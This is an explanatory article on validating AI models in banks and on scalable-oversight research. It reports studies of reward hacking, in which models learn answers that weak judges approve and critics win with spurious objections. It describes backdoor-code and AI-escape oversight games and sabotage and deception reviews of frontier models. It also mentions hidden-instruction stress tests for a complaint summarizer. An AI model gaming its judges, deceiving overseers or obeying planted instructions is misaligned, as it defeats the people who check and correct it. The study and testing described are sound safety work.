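The case for complex models is that lending mistakes hurt people, and a more accurate model can approve borrowers whom a cruder one would wrongly refuse and turn down loans that would end in default. In the FinRegLab study, the complex models generally had both better accuracy and smaller disparities between groups. Upstart told the FDIC that in 2023 its model could approve 101% more applicants than a traditional one, and 116% more Black applicants, at much lower interest rates. These are the company's own figures, and the comparison again mixes a new method with new data. They are compatible with the monitor's findings, since a model can improve on traditional lending and still leave a disparity that a different version would narrow.

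Supporters of readable models can point out that validators must judge a credit model before its loans have had time to default. Validators can see a strange coefficient in a scorecard on the first day, but they may not discover a strange combination of inputs in a boosted-tree model until it causes losses. Explanation tools help, but they are themselves models of the credit model, so they need validation too. Both sides should want to know how much accuracy a readable model would lose on the same data. In the FinRegLab study, at least two of the simpler designs made less than one extra mistake per 100 pairs of borrowers. Avoiding those mistakes might be worth a great deal to a lender with millions of customers but very little to a small lender.

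US regulators leave this choice mostly to the banks. In the 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and its partners accept that for some models, interpretability measures or comparison with other models "may be more practical" than a review of theory. They do not say how good an explanation has to be. They acknowledge that a bank may not receive the code or data behind a vendor's model, but still expect the bank to understand the model's design and monitor its results. For a bank that lends through a platform like Upstart, comparing predictions with outcomes may be the most informative test it can run on its own.

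The ECB (2025) set conditions for machine-learning models when it revised its guide to the internal models that banks use for capital requirements. Machine-learning models must be adequately explainable, and their performance must justify their complexity, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025). The ECB added the section on machine learning after banks asked for clarification, and a later update keeps both conditions, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*. The second condition requires a bank to show that the added complexity is justified, which it can hardly do without building a simpler model for comparison.

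## Generative AI in banks

A machine-learning credit model is hard to interpret, but it produces one number for one purpose, and the lender eventually learns whether the borrower repaid. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, often has no fixed purpose and no later outcome to check its output against. WatersTechnology's *Model risk in the age of generative AI* reports that banks have quickly adopted large language models for tasks that range from writing emails to assessing credit risk and predicting which trades will fail. Most banks let staff use assistants built on these models without validating the assistants first, and in April 2026 US supervisors left generative AI out of their new guidance. A validator can't test everything a language model might do, but can test it for one use with methods similar to those used to evaluate a credit model.

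### Why the usual tools fit badly

Validators normally start from a model's purpose. A model built to estimate borrower defaults has one purpose, but an assistant responds to whatever an employee types. In WatersTechnology's *Generative AI brings testing times for modelers*, the lead model validator at the US bank Flagstar compares bank validation to the tests people expect from the makers of cars and toasters. Unlike a toaster's maker, who knows what customers will do with it, a language model's developer doesn't know whether a bank will use the model to polish a memo or to summarize a borrower's accounts.

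Outcomes analysis is difficult because many tasks have no single right answer. Two good summaries of the same customer complaint may have almost no sentences in common, and no later event shows which was better. Some tasks are easier to score. Maheshwari's *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management* presents a case in which a language model reduces the number of alerts from sanctions screening, the search for customers and payments that a bank is legally forbidden to handle. An investigator can usually establish whether an alert was genuine, so a validator can count the model's mistakes.

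A language model may also answer the same question differently each time without anything having gone wrong, whereas a scorecard that gave the same applicant a different score would have a fault. The conference organizer Informa Connect advises validators to study the distribution of answers over repeated runs instead of checking whether they can reproduce a single answer.

When a VaR model fails its backtest, risk managers can trace the failure to a component, such as an out-of-date series of market prices, and repair it. Risk.net's *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math* points out that language models can't be broken down into components like this. A bank may be able to change its instructions to the model or restrict its use, but it usually can't find and fix the faulty part.

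Most banks rent their language models from a vendor. A bank typically can't inspect the training data or the model's parameters, and the vendor may replace the model while keeping the product's name. The bank's test results then describe a model it no longer uses. A traditional vendor model may be just as secret, but it changes much less often.

### Productivity tools or models

Under the 2011 guidance, supervisors expected banks to validate models before using them. According to Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, most banks avoided this step with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and similar applications by classifying them as productivity tools. They had a reasonable argument, because the guidance defined a model by its quantitative estimates, and an assistant that drafts an email isn't estimating anything in the usual sense. The argument is much weaker when an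 employee asks the same assistant how risky a borrower is.

Risk.net surveyed 13 banks for Xiao's *The do-it-all machine* (2026). Risk.net's *Risk Management* page reports that only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default. The others, including Citi and JPMorgan, decided whether to validate a model based on its level of risk. Such a bank might validate a language model that screens loan applications but not one that takes meeting notes.

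Many in the industry defend the decision to skip validation, mainly because they think banks must keep up in using AI. Some also doubt that validation is possible. The head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net that "you cannot validate a foundation model" (a general-purpose model on which others build applications). This person did not think Copilot should be validated at all.

Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, disagrees. In a March 2026 paper in the *Journal of Operational Risk*, Sharma recommended that banks classify both the generative system and each application built on it as models, and validate them before use. Sharma accepts that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional way and that validation can't be exhaustive. Its purpose, in Sharma's view, is to reveal risks such as hallucination (stating something false or invented as fact) so that the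 bank can manage them. Sharma also recommends other controls, including human review and a library of approved prompts. Sharma based the recommendation on tests but withheld the results as confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much validation helped.

A bank that wants a foundation model to summarize complaints needs to know only how often the model gets those summaries wrong. The bank can measure that, even though no test can cover every use of the model. For trivial uses, even this measurement may take more effort than it is worth. If an employee asks for a politer version of an email and reads it before sending, that check is probably enough.

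The productivity-tool label applies to the product, but the risk depends on how employees use it. An employee who begins by polishing emails may later ask the assistant to summarize a borrower's accounts for a loan decision, without anyone having to reclassify the tool. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes a similar error in the early 2000s, when regulators and the market for a time treated all AAA-rated debt as low risk, whether it was ordinary corporate debt or the top slice of a pool of riskier mortgage securities. The label also appeals to business units because it removes the delay of a review.

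### What US regulators have done

A footnote in the 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies described as "novel and rapidly evolving." (Agentic AI can take actions, such as sending a payment, as well as produce text.) The exclusion does not cover other machine-learning models, such as those that score loans. The agencies wrote that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. They did not excuse banks from validating language models, although the guidance does not say how to do it.

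According to the consulting firm Protiviti (2026), the agencies committed to publishing a request for information on AI models. Agencies use such requests to gather evidence and opinions from the public, often before writing new guidance. CIMCON, which sells model-risk software, later wrote that the agencies had given no timeline, and it is unclear whether they have issued the request since. In June, Stanley (2026) argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still had to face the risks even though regulators had signaled that the technology was moving too fast for definitive guidance.

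State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them small. Their umbrella group acted next, publishing a guide for examiners in September 2026. The guide contains questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers for a bank's AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

On November 4, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The OCC took the term from an executive order and uses it for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, including ordinary chatbots and machine-learning credit models. The title is misleading to anyone who knows the term from AI research, where it usually means a system far more capable than people at almost everything. The OCC notes that the framework is more relevant to generative and agentic systems, because the 2026 guidance already covers the rest.

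The framework does not bind banks. The OCC does not even expect them to use it to assess themselves, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains. The framework can still influence banks, because those that read it will know what examiners are likely to ask.

The OCC suggests that some principles of model risk management may be useful for validating generative AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to the consequences of failure, the variability of the output, and how often the model changes, whether on its own or through its vendor. It may also document what the system is and isn't supposed to do, who may use it and which data it can reach. This would give the validator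 a defined purpose for the system, which a general assistant lacks. The OCC also suggests monitoring rare failures that could do serious harm, since average performance can conceal them.

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers, based mainly on what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given the system, and how closely people supervise it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. Under this approach, a bank would put the same language model in a low tier for polishing emails and a higher one for closing complaints, a difference it would miss if it classified the whole product as a productivity tool.

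The OCC distinguishes a *human in the loop*, who approves each output before the bank uses it, from a *human on the loop*, who watches the system and can step in. Morrison Foerster lists the volume of work among the factors that may determine which is suitable. An employee who must approve 500 complaint summaries a day would need more than eight hours at a minute each, and a minute may not be long enough to read the original complaint.

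British officials have put less weight on this kind of review. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. A bank that is accountable for the result can't excuse a bad decision by showing that an employee approved it. The OCC differs mostly in emphasis, because its framework also covers who is accountable for each use. But most banks in a Risk.net survey expected supervisors to ease their scrutiny of model risk in the US and tighten it in Europe (*Model risk managers see growing regulatory divergence*).

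### Testing a language model for one use

Suppose a bank wants a language model to summarize written complaints for the staff who answer them. The validator first decides what counts as an error, such as inventing a fact or omitting one that would change how staff handle the complaint. The bank decides before the test that it will accept errors in at most 5% of summaries. The validator also records the model's version, instructions and settings, since a change in any of them could change the results.

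Next, the validator draws 400 complaints at random from the past year and keeps them as a fixed test set, which the developers should not see. Otherwise the developers could keep rewording the model's instructions until it did well on those 400 complaints, without improving it on others.

Two employees then grade one summary of each complaint without seeing each other's answers. They have no reference summary to compare it with, so they apply criteria such as those Informa Connect lists. *Faithfulness* is whether the summary is true to the complaint, *groundedness* is whether the complaint supports each statement, and *completeness* concerns what the summary leaves out.

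The graders may agree less than it seems. If each flags 12 of the 400 summaries but only four of these overlap, they agree on 96% of all summaries but on only four of the 20 that either flagged. The validator should then define an error more precisely and have the summaries graded again, because the error count is unreliable until the graders mostly agree on which summaries are wrong.

Suppose they settle on 12 errors in the 400 complaints, a rate of 3%. That is well below the bank's limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%, so the test doesn't rule out a rate slightly above the limit.

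Running each complaint five times helps to show what kind of errors these are. Suppose 60 of the resulting 2,000 summaries contain errors, again 3%. If the model got 12 complaints wrong all five times, it consistently fails on certain complaints, and the bank may be able to send that type straight to a person. The extra runs then add no information about the overall error rate, because they repeat the same 12 failures. If the model instead got 60 complaints wrong once each, almost any complaint could produce a bad summary. The runs are then close to independent, and the interval narrows to about 2.3% to 3.8%.

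The bank could also have people grade more summaries, but that is slow and expensive. Many banks therefore automate part of the testing with an AI grader, a second language model that reads each complaint and its summary and flags likely errors. The validator first has to calibrate the grader against human judgments. Suppose it flags nine of the 12 summaries that people judged wrong and eight of the 388 they judged acceptable. It caught 75% of the errors in this sample, but with only 12 errors to test it on, the true share it catches could be anywhere from about 47% to 91%.

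The validator can deal with this uncertainty by having people check some of the grader's work on a larger sample. The AI grader reads summaries of 4,000 other complaints and flags 180. People check all of those, plus a random 400 of the summaries that the grader passed:

| AI grader's decision | Summaries | Checked by people | Errors people found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 180 | 95 | 95 |
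| Passed | 3,820 | 400 | 3 | 29 |
| Total | 4,000 | 580 | 98 | 124 |

Three errors in 400 is 0.75%, which implies about 29 errors among the 3,820 summaries the grader passed. The estimated error rate is 124 out of 4,000, or 3.1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.3% to 4.6%. The model now meets the 5% limit, and people have read 580 summaries instead of 4,000. Counting every flag as an error would have given 4.5%, almost one and a half times the estimate. If the grader had missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms, that count would have been too low.

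Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the three errors among the summaries the grader passed. Having people check more of the passed summaries would narrow the interval further, while running the AI grader on another 4,000 summaries without extra human checks would narrow it much less.

Finally, the validator tries stress inputs, which are difficult cases that rarely appear in a random sample. One complaint might contain two separate disputes, another might mention the crucial fact only on its last page, and a third might include a hidden instruction telling the model to describe the complaint as resolved. The validator reports these results separately because hand-picked cases can't be used to estimate the ordinary error rate. If none of 100 hidden instructions works, the validator can rule out a success rate above about 3% for instructions of that kind, but not for other kinds that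 an attacker may well think of.

### Repeating the test after approval

When the vendor changes the model, the validator can rerun the fixed test set. Suppose the old version made 12 errors on the 400 complaints and the new one makes 20. Only one version got the answer wrong on 20 of the complaints, the new version on 14 and the old one on six. If the versions were equally good, those 20 complaints would split evenly on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Fourteen is only 1.8 standard deviations above the expected ten, so the validator can't be confident that the new version is worse. A test on 400 cases will detect a drastic deterioration, but it may miss a rise in the error rate from 3% to 5%.

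The employees who read the summaries also need testing, because the bank relies on them to catch the model's errors. The validator can plant 50 summaries with known errors among the employees' ordinary work. If they catch 30, their success rate is 60%, give or take about 13 percentage points. At an error rate of 3.1%, 10,000 complaints would produce about 310 faulty summaries, and employees who catch 60% of them would miss about 124.

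Sharma calls human review the single most important control against hallucination, but only one in five banks use tools to formally monitor how well human review of generative AI works, according to WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*. Four of the six global systemically important banks that answered do so, tracking measures such as how many errors reviewers detect.

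### AI as validator

AI graders already do some of a validator's work. Risk.net's study of 44 banks, summarized on its *Model Risk* page, found that banks vary widely in how much they automate tests of generative AI, and that few let AI graders sign off without a person. In 2024, Risk.net's *Bot's job?* reported that some quantitative analysts doubted AI could validate banks' models, while supervisors cautiously welcomed the idea. AI has become far more capable since then, so the doubts about its ability may be out of date.

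A more capable grader can still share the mistakes of the model it checks, as two credit models can. Suppose a language model's summaries regularly treat "I did not authorize my brother to make this payment" as meaning that the customer made the payment. An AI grader from the same vendor that misreads the sentence in the same way will pass those summaries. The bank would find out only if people also checked some of the summaries the grader passed. A grader from another vendor reduces this danger but does not remove it, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

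AI is easier to trust when it searches for a model's failures than when it certifies that there are none. If the AI writes 1,000 unusual complaints and reports that the model mishandled 40 of them, an employee can read those 40 to check. If it finds no failures, the employee can't tell whether the model is good or the search was poor.

### More models for the same staff

Validators were busy before generative AI arrived. Risk.net's study found that model risk teams were taking on more AI work without more resources. Some teams look after 25 to 74 models, while one very large US bank has between 2,500 and 4,999. In *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, banks complained of spending scarce resources validating models of limited importance.

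A 2026 survey by ProSight, a financial industry association, found that banks of all sizes had fewer full-time model risk staff than they considered ideal. Most also needed more people for work other than validation. Nearly one in three did not review their lowest-risk models on a fixed schedule and preferred to validate them when something changed. The 2026 guidance makes this easier because it no longer calls for an annual review.

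These shortages are the best practical argument against validating every generative application by default. Xiao's feature describes banks facing hundreds or thousands of these applications. At three weeks of work each, 500 applications would keep 33 validators busy for a year, and a new version of the underlying model could require testing them all again. Fixed test sets and AI graders reduce the work of repeating a test, but someone still has to define the errors and grade the first few hundred cases for each use.

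Banks can instead reserve full validation for the riskiest uses, but to do so they need to know how their staff use generative AI. ProSight found that more banks are recording AI in inventories separate from their other models. Most banks in Risk.net's study have set up committees to govern AI, but responsibility is fragmented. A third keep no logs of their generative AI models, and few review prompts systematically.

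Much of the later checking depends on logs, which are cheap compared with validators. Researchers needed such a record to detect the European loan officers who re-entered applicants' details. Without logs, a bank can't draw a random sample of real requests to test or notice that an assistant approved for drafting emails is now being used to summarize borrowers' accounts.

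## Experiments in which weaker overseers check stronger AI models

An employee who reads a customer's complaint can usually tell whether a language model has summarized it correctly. As AI models take on work that few people can do, the person or program checking them may no longer be able to tell whether the work is correct. AI researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*. They study it by having a weak overseer judge a stronger model's answers to questions whose correct answers they already know. They then count how often the overseer is right with and without help. The overseer is usually a less capable AI model, which costs less than a person and can make thousands of judgments.

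### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained a strong model on labels that a weaker model had produced. The strong model might copy the weaker model's mistakes. But it may already be able to do the task, in which case the labels mainly specify which task its trainers want it to do. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 90% if it trained on correct answers. If it reaches 75% with the weak labels, it has recovered half the gap. Burns and colleagues found that weak labels could bring out abilities in the strong model.

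A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the main limits to the teacher and the training objective. The teacher has to be accurate on new cases and well calibrated, and the student must not train so long that it starts fitting the teacher's errors.

In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024), judges were more accurate with debaters than with a consultant that had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

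That comparison makes debate look better than it is, because a consultant who must defend a falsehood is a poor source of help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that Khan and colleagues found their gains when the judge had to answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. The debaters could help by quoting it, and their advantage shrank when the judge could read it too. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the gains were small or absent on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full.

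McAleese and colleagues (2024) gave human reviewers model-written critiques of code that other models had written. The critiques helped the reviewers find flaws, but some described problems that did not exist, so the reviewers had to check the critiques too.

### Oversight across a wider gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chances change as the other model gets stronger. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight, and rated each model's skill on each side with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer has a rating of *G* and its opponent *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

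1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11. Engels and colleagues measured models' general ability by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

They then calculated how well *nested oversight* would work. In this scheme, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and every step has to succeed.

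| Game | The overseer's task | How the experimenters knew the truth | Calculated success across a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | The questions had known answers | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one secret killer among the players | The game assigned the roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malicious function in a program | The attacker had to supply an input that triggered it | 10.0% |
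| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping a fictional company | A third model decided whether it had escaped | 9.4% |

The rates are not directly comparable, because a judge who picks between two debaters at random is right half the time. Wargames had no independent ground truth, so the third model's judgment was the only standard of correctness.

Adding an intermediate overseer is worthwhile only for tasks that favor the overseer to begin with, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an overseer beats an opponent of equal general ability 10 times out of 11, and each extra point of general ability adds a point of skill on either side. Against a model 400 points stronger, the overseer succeeds 50% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. If the overseer instead beats an equally able opponent only half the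 time, direct oversight across the same gap succeeds 9% of the time and the two-step chain 6%.

Debate looked promising because, on the main set of questions, judges improved with general ability while debaters did not get better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did. This was mostly because stronger attackers more often produced a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. Engels and colleagues caution that people would have found many of these backdoors obvious, and that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other.

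### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues removed two unusual features of the earlier debates by showing the judge the whole problem and not making any model argue for an answer it would otherwise have rejected. A strong model proposed a solution, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The experimenters determined the correct verdicts using test cases for 976 programming problems and hidden solutions to 120 visual logic puzzles.

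They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. The last column compares debate with a consultancy in which the proposer defended its own solution and there was no critic.

| Task | Stronger model | Weaker judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
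|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct solutions as before. The critic could point to something the judge could check, such as an input that makes the program fail.

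In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. These judges also checked the solutions much less often after receiving a critique, and treated its objections as testimony to summarize. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it evaluates solutions better than the judge does and the judge verifies its claims, but they consider this a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

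A less adversarial format may suit judges who cannot follow a debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' performance by 6.3% on average but worsened that of two stronger groups by 3.7% and 2.8%. The stronger judges could probably learn something from the conflict in a debate. A weak judge who relies on the two models' agreement can also miss a mistake they share, as can a validator who relies on agreement between two credit models.

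### Training a model to satisfy a weaker judge

A judge's errors matter more when developers use its verdicts to train the stronger model, because the model can learn to give wrong answers that the judge accepts. This is called *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judging its answers. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model started slightly below the judge's level and soon passed it.

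The judge voted eight times on each solution. If it approved the solution six times, for example, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25, which rewarded the critic for finding fault. A single model learned both roles. The experimenters had an answer key but used it only to evaluate the results, except in a comparison run where they trained a model directly on the correct answers.

Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the model trained on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last figures. The two-point gain is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer with the critic. That matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

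The critic could also learn to fool the judge. In preliminary runs, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favored long text. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words, which solved that problem but sometimes left too little room for a clear explanation. They report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) also raised accuracy, but that the critic there learned to win with spurious objections.

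### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

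After reading a debate, people chose correctly 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. After an exchange with a single consultant, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but it didn't make the participants reliable. If 92 people judged the debates, which would fit the percentages, the 95% interval for their final accuracy would run from about 47% to 67%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's judgments by weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

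Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Their test gives a p-value of 1.0 for that rise, so it is not evidence of a real effect.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently than it helped people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. That drop could be due to chance. These models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than the people did. Still, developers who replace human judges with AI ones to save money may not get the same benefit from debate.

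### Proofs that a small program can check

In all these experiments, the overseer sometimes approves a wrong answer. In mathematics, *formal proofs* can make such mistakes very rare. Mathematicians normally skip steps that an expert reader can supply, but a formal proof breaks the argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one. Lean is a widely used language for such proofs, and its *kernel*, the program that does the final checking, is small compared with the proofs it checks. The kernel can check a proof without any information about how it was found, just as someone who knows only the rules of chess can confirm that every move in a grandmaster's game was legal.

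Checking a proof takes less skill than writing one, and the same is true of scoring a bank's forecasts. But a validator has to wait to see which borrowers default and then allow for chance, while a proof check is immediate and covers every case in the theorem. Persuasive writing can sway a judge in a debate but has no effect on a proof check.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It says that waves can focus extremely sharply only for very short times. Guth, Wang and Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, according to 杨's Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026). OpenAI's models found a proof for every dimension on October 18, and OpenAI had a formal version in Lean the next day. No mathematician had found such a proof in 35 years, but anyone can now download the files and check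 them by computer.

Ordinary proofs are much harder to check. When OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems in February, it wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Even expert review misses errors. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that when the startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that no person had fully understood, it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers.

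### What people still have to check

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people must still check that the statement means what they intended. Lean's reference manual makes this a condition for trusting a check, along with the honesty of whoever wrote the software libraries the proof imports. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so the kernel will accept a valid proof that 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who reads the minus sign in the usual way will misunderstand what it proves.

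This task can be small even when the proof is long. In a run that began in early August 2026, Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof runs to about 13 million lines, and Anthropic reports that the only Lean people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a comparison program confirmed that the theorem matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. A skeptic can therefore read that line and the definitions behind it, and leave Lean's kernel to check the proof. Statements about more complicated objects need longer definitions, where a mistake is easier to miss.

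Such checking can fall behind when results arrive in bulk. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results, 42% of them with complete Lean proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that four days later, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

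A reader also has to check how much of a paper the formal proof covers. Later that month, OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds roughly that any method for solving every case of a standard logic problem with *n* variables takes time that grows exponentially with *n*. The paper gives a running time of about 2 to the power *n* log log *n* / √log *n*, ignoring constants. The Lean proof has (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*, which gives a longer running time (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). Either running time is short enough to disprove the hypothesis, but Lean's kernel has checked only the longer one.

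The difference was larger in December, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, which is enough for a disproof. The six accompanying papers argue that there are infinitely many. The Lean proof also takes a different route from the main paper, so it confirms the paper's conclusion but not its argument.

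The checker itself can contain errors. In July the developers of Lean (2026) fixed a bug that a malicious program could have used to make the kernel accept a false theorem. Running a second, independently written checker reduces this risk.

Experts may have a correct proof and still lack an explanation of the result. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses an AI proof of a result that Yuen had left open in 2016. Yuen presumed the proof was correct because a Lean version reportedly existed, but expected to need time to understand it. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its October 26 manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organize groups to study them.

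### The missing answer key

The debate and training experiments all depended on an answer key, such as a set of test cases, a reference solution or a statement the researchers knew to be false. Real work often has no answer key. Kenton and colleagues point out that if developers had correct labels, they would train on them directly and not need an AI judge. Developers want AI judges for tasks such as summarizing long documents, open-ended research and decisions that involve competing values.

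Without an answer key, researchers may be unable to tell whether training made a model more or less accurate. Suppose a judge approves 70% of a model's answers before training and 85% afterward. The model's accuracy may have risen from 65% to 80%, or it may have fallen to 55% while the model learned to give answers the judge approves. Kenton and colleagues could tell the difference only because they had the correct answers.

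The experiments also provide little evidence about whether oversight works as well on tasks without an answer key. Problems with definite answers may be easier to oversee, since a critic can often point to a specific error that the judge can confirm. A lender has a similar difficulty when it uses approved borrowers' repayment records to predict how the people it rejected would have repaid. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing whether a critic outperforms the judge, and whether the judge verifies the critic's objections, before relying on the critic. The first test needs an answer key, and the researchers leave open whether their findings extend to tasks that a program can't score.

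Developers can build partial answer keys. They can pay specialists to spend days on a random sample of answers, as a bank pays people to grade some of its complaint summaries. This fails once the work is beyond the specialists as well. Developers can also plant errors and count how many the overseer finds. The count measures only how well the overseer catches planted errors, and a capable model's own mistakes may be subtler.

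Checking a formal proof requires an exact statement of what to prove, but no answer key. Mathematicians can often write such a statement, and so can programmers who want to show that a sorting program always returns its list in order. But nobody has defined claims such as "this summary leaves out nothing important" precisely enough for a proof checker to verify them.

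## Outside reviews of frontier AI models

Frontier AI developers do most of the checking of their own models, and they want to release them. In recent years, several have also let outsiders test a model or read the developer's argument that it is safe. These reviews are the closest equivalent to independent validation at a bank. The best reviewers have the skill to find serious faults, but they depend on the developers for access, and none can stop a release.

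### Who reviews the models, and with what access

Employees know a model best and can study it for months, but they work for the company that hopes to sell it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, therefore came out with two reviews. Two other people at Anthropic wrote one, and METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, wrote the other. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review by its own model, Claude. Claude may catch errors in the argument, but its approval is weak evidence that Claude is safe.

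METR, an independent organization, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research, also independent, tests whether models deceive people or pursue hidden goals. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test whether models pose dangers such as helping with cyberattacks, usually under voluntary agreements with developers.

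METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows how much access can vary. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and Anthropic gave it a little extra information. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and wrote that a more confident answer would need more time, tests and information. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

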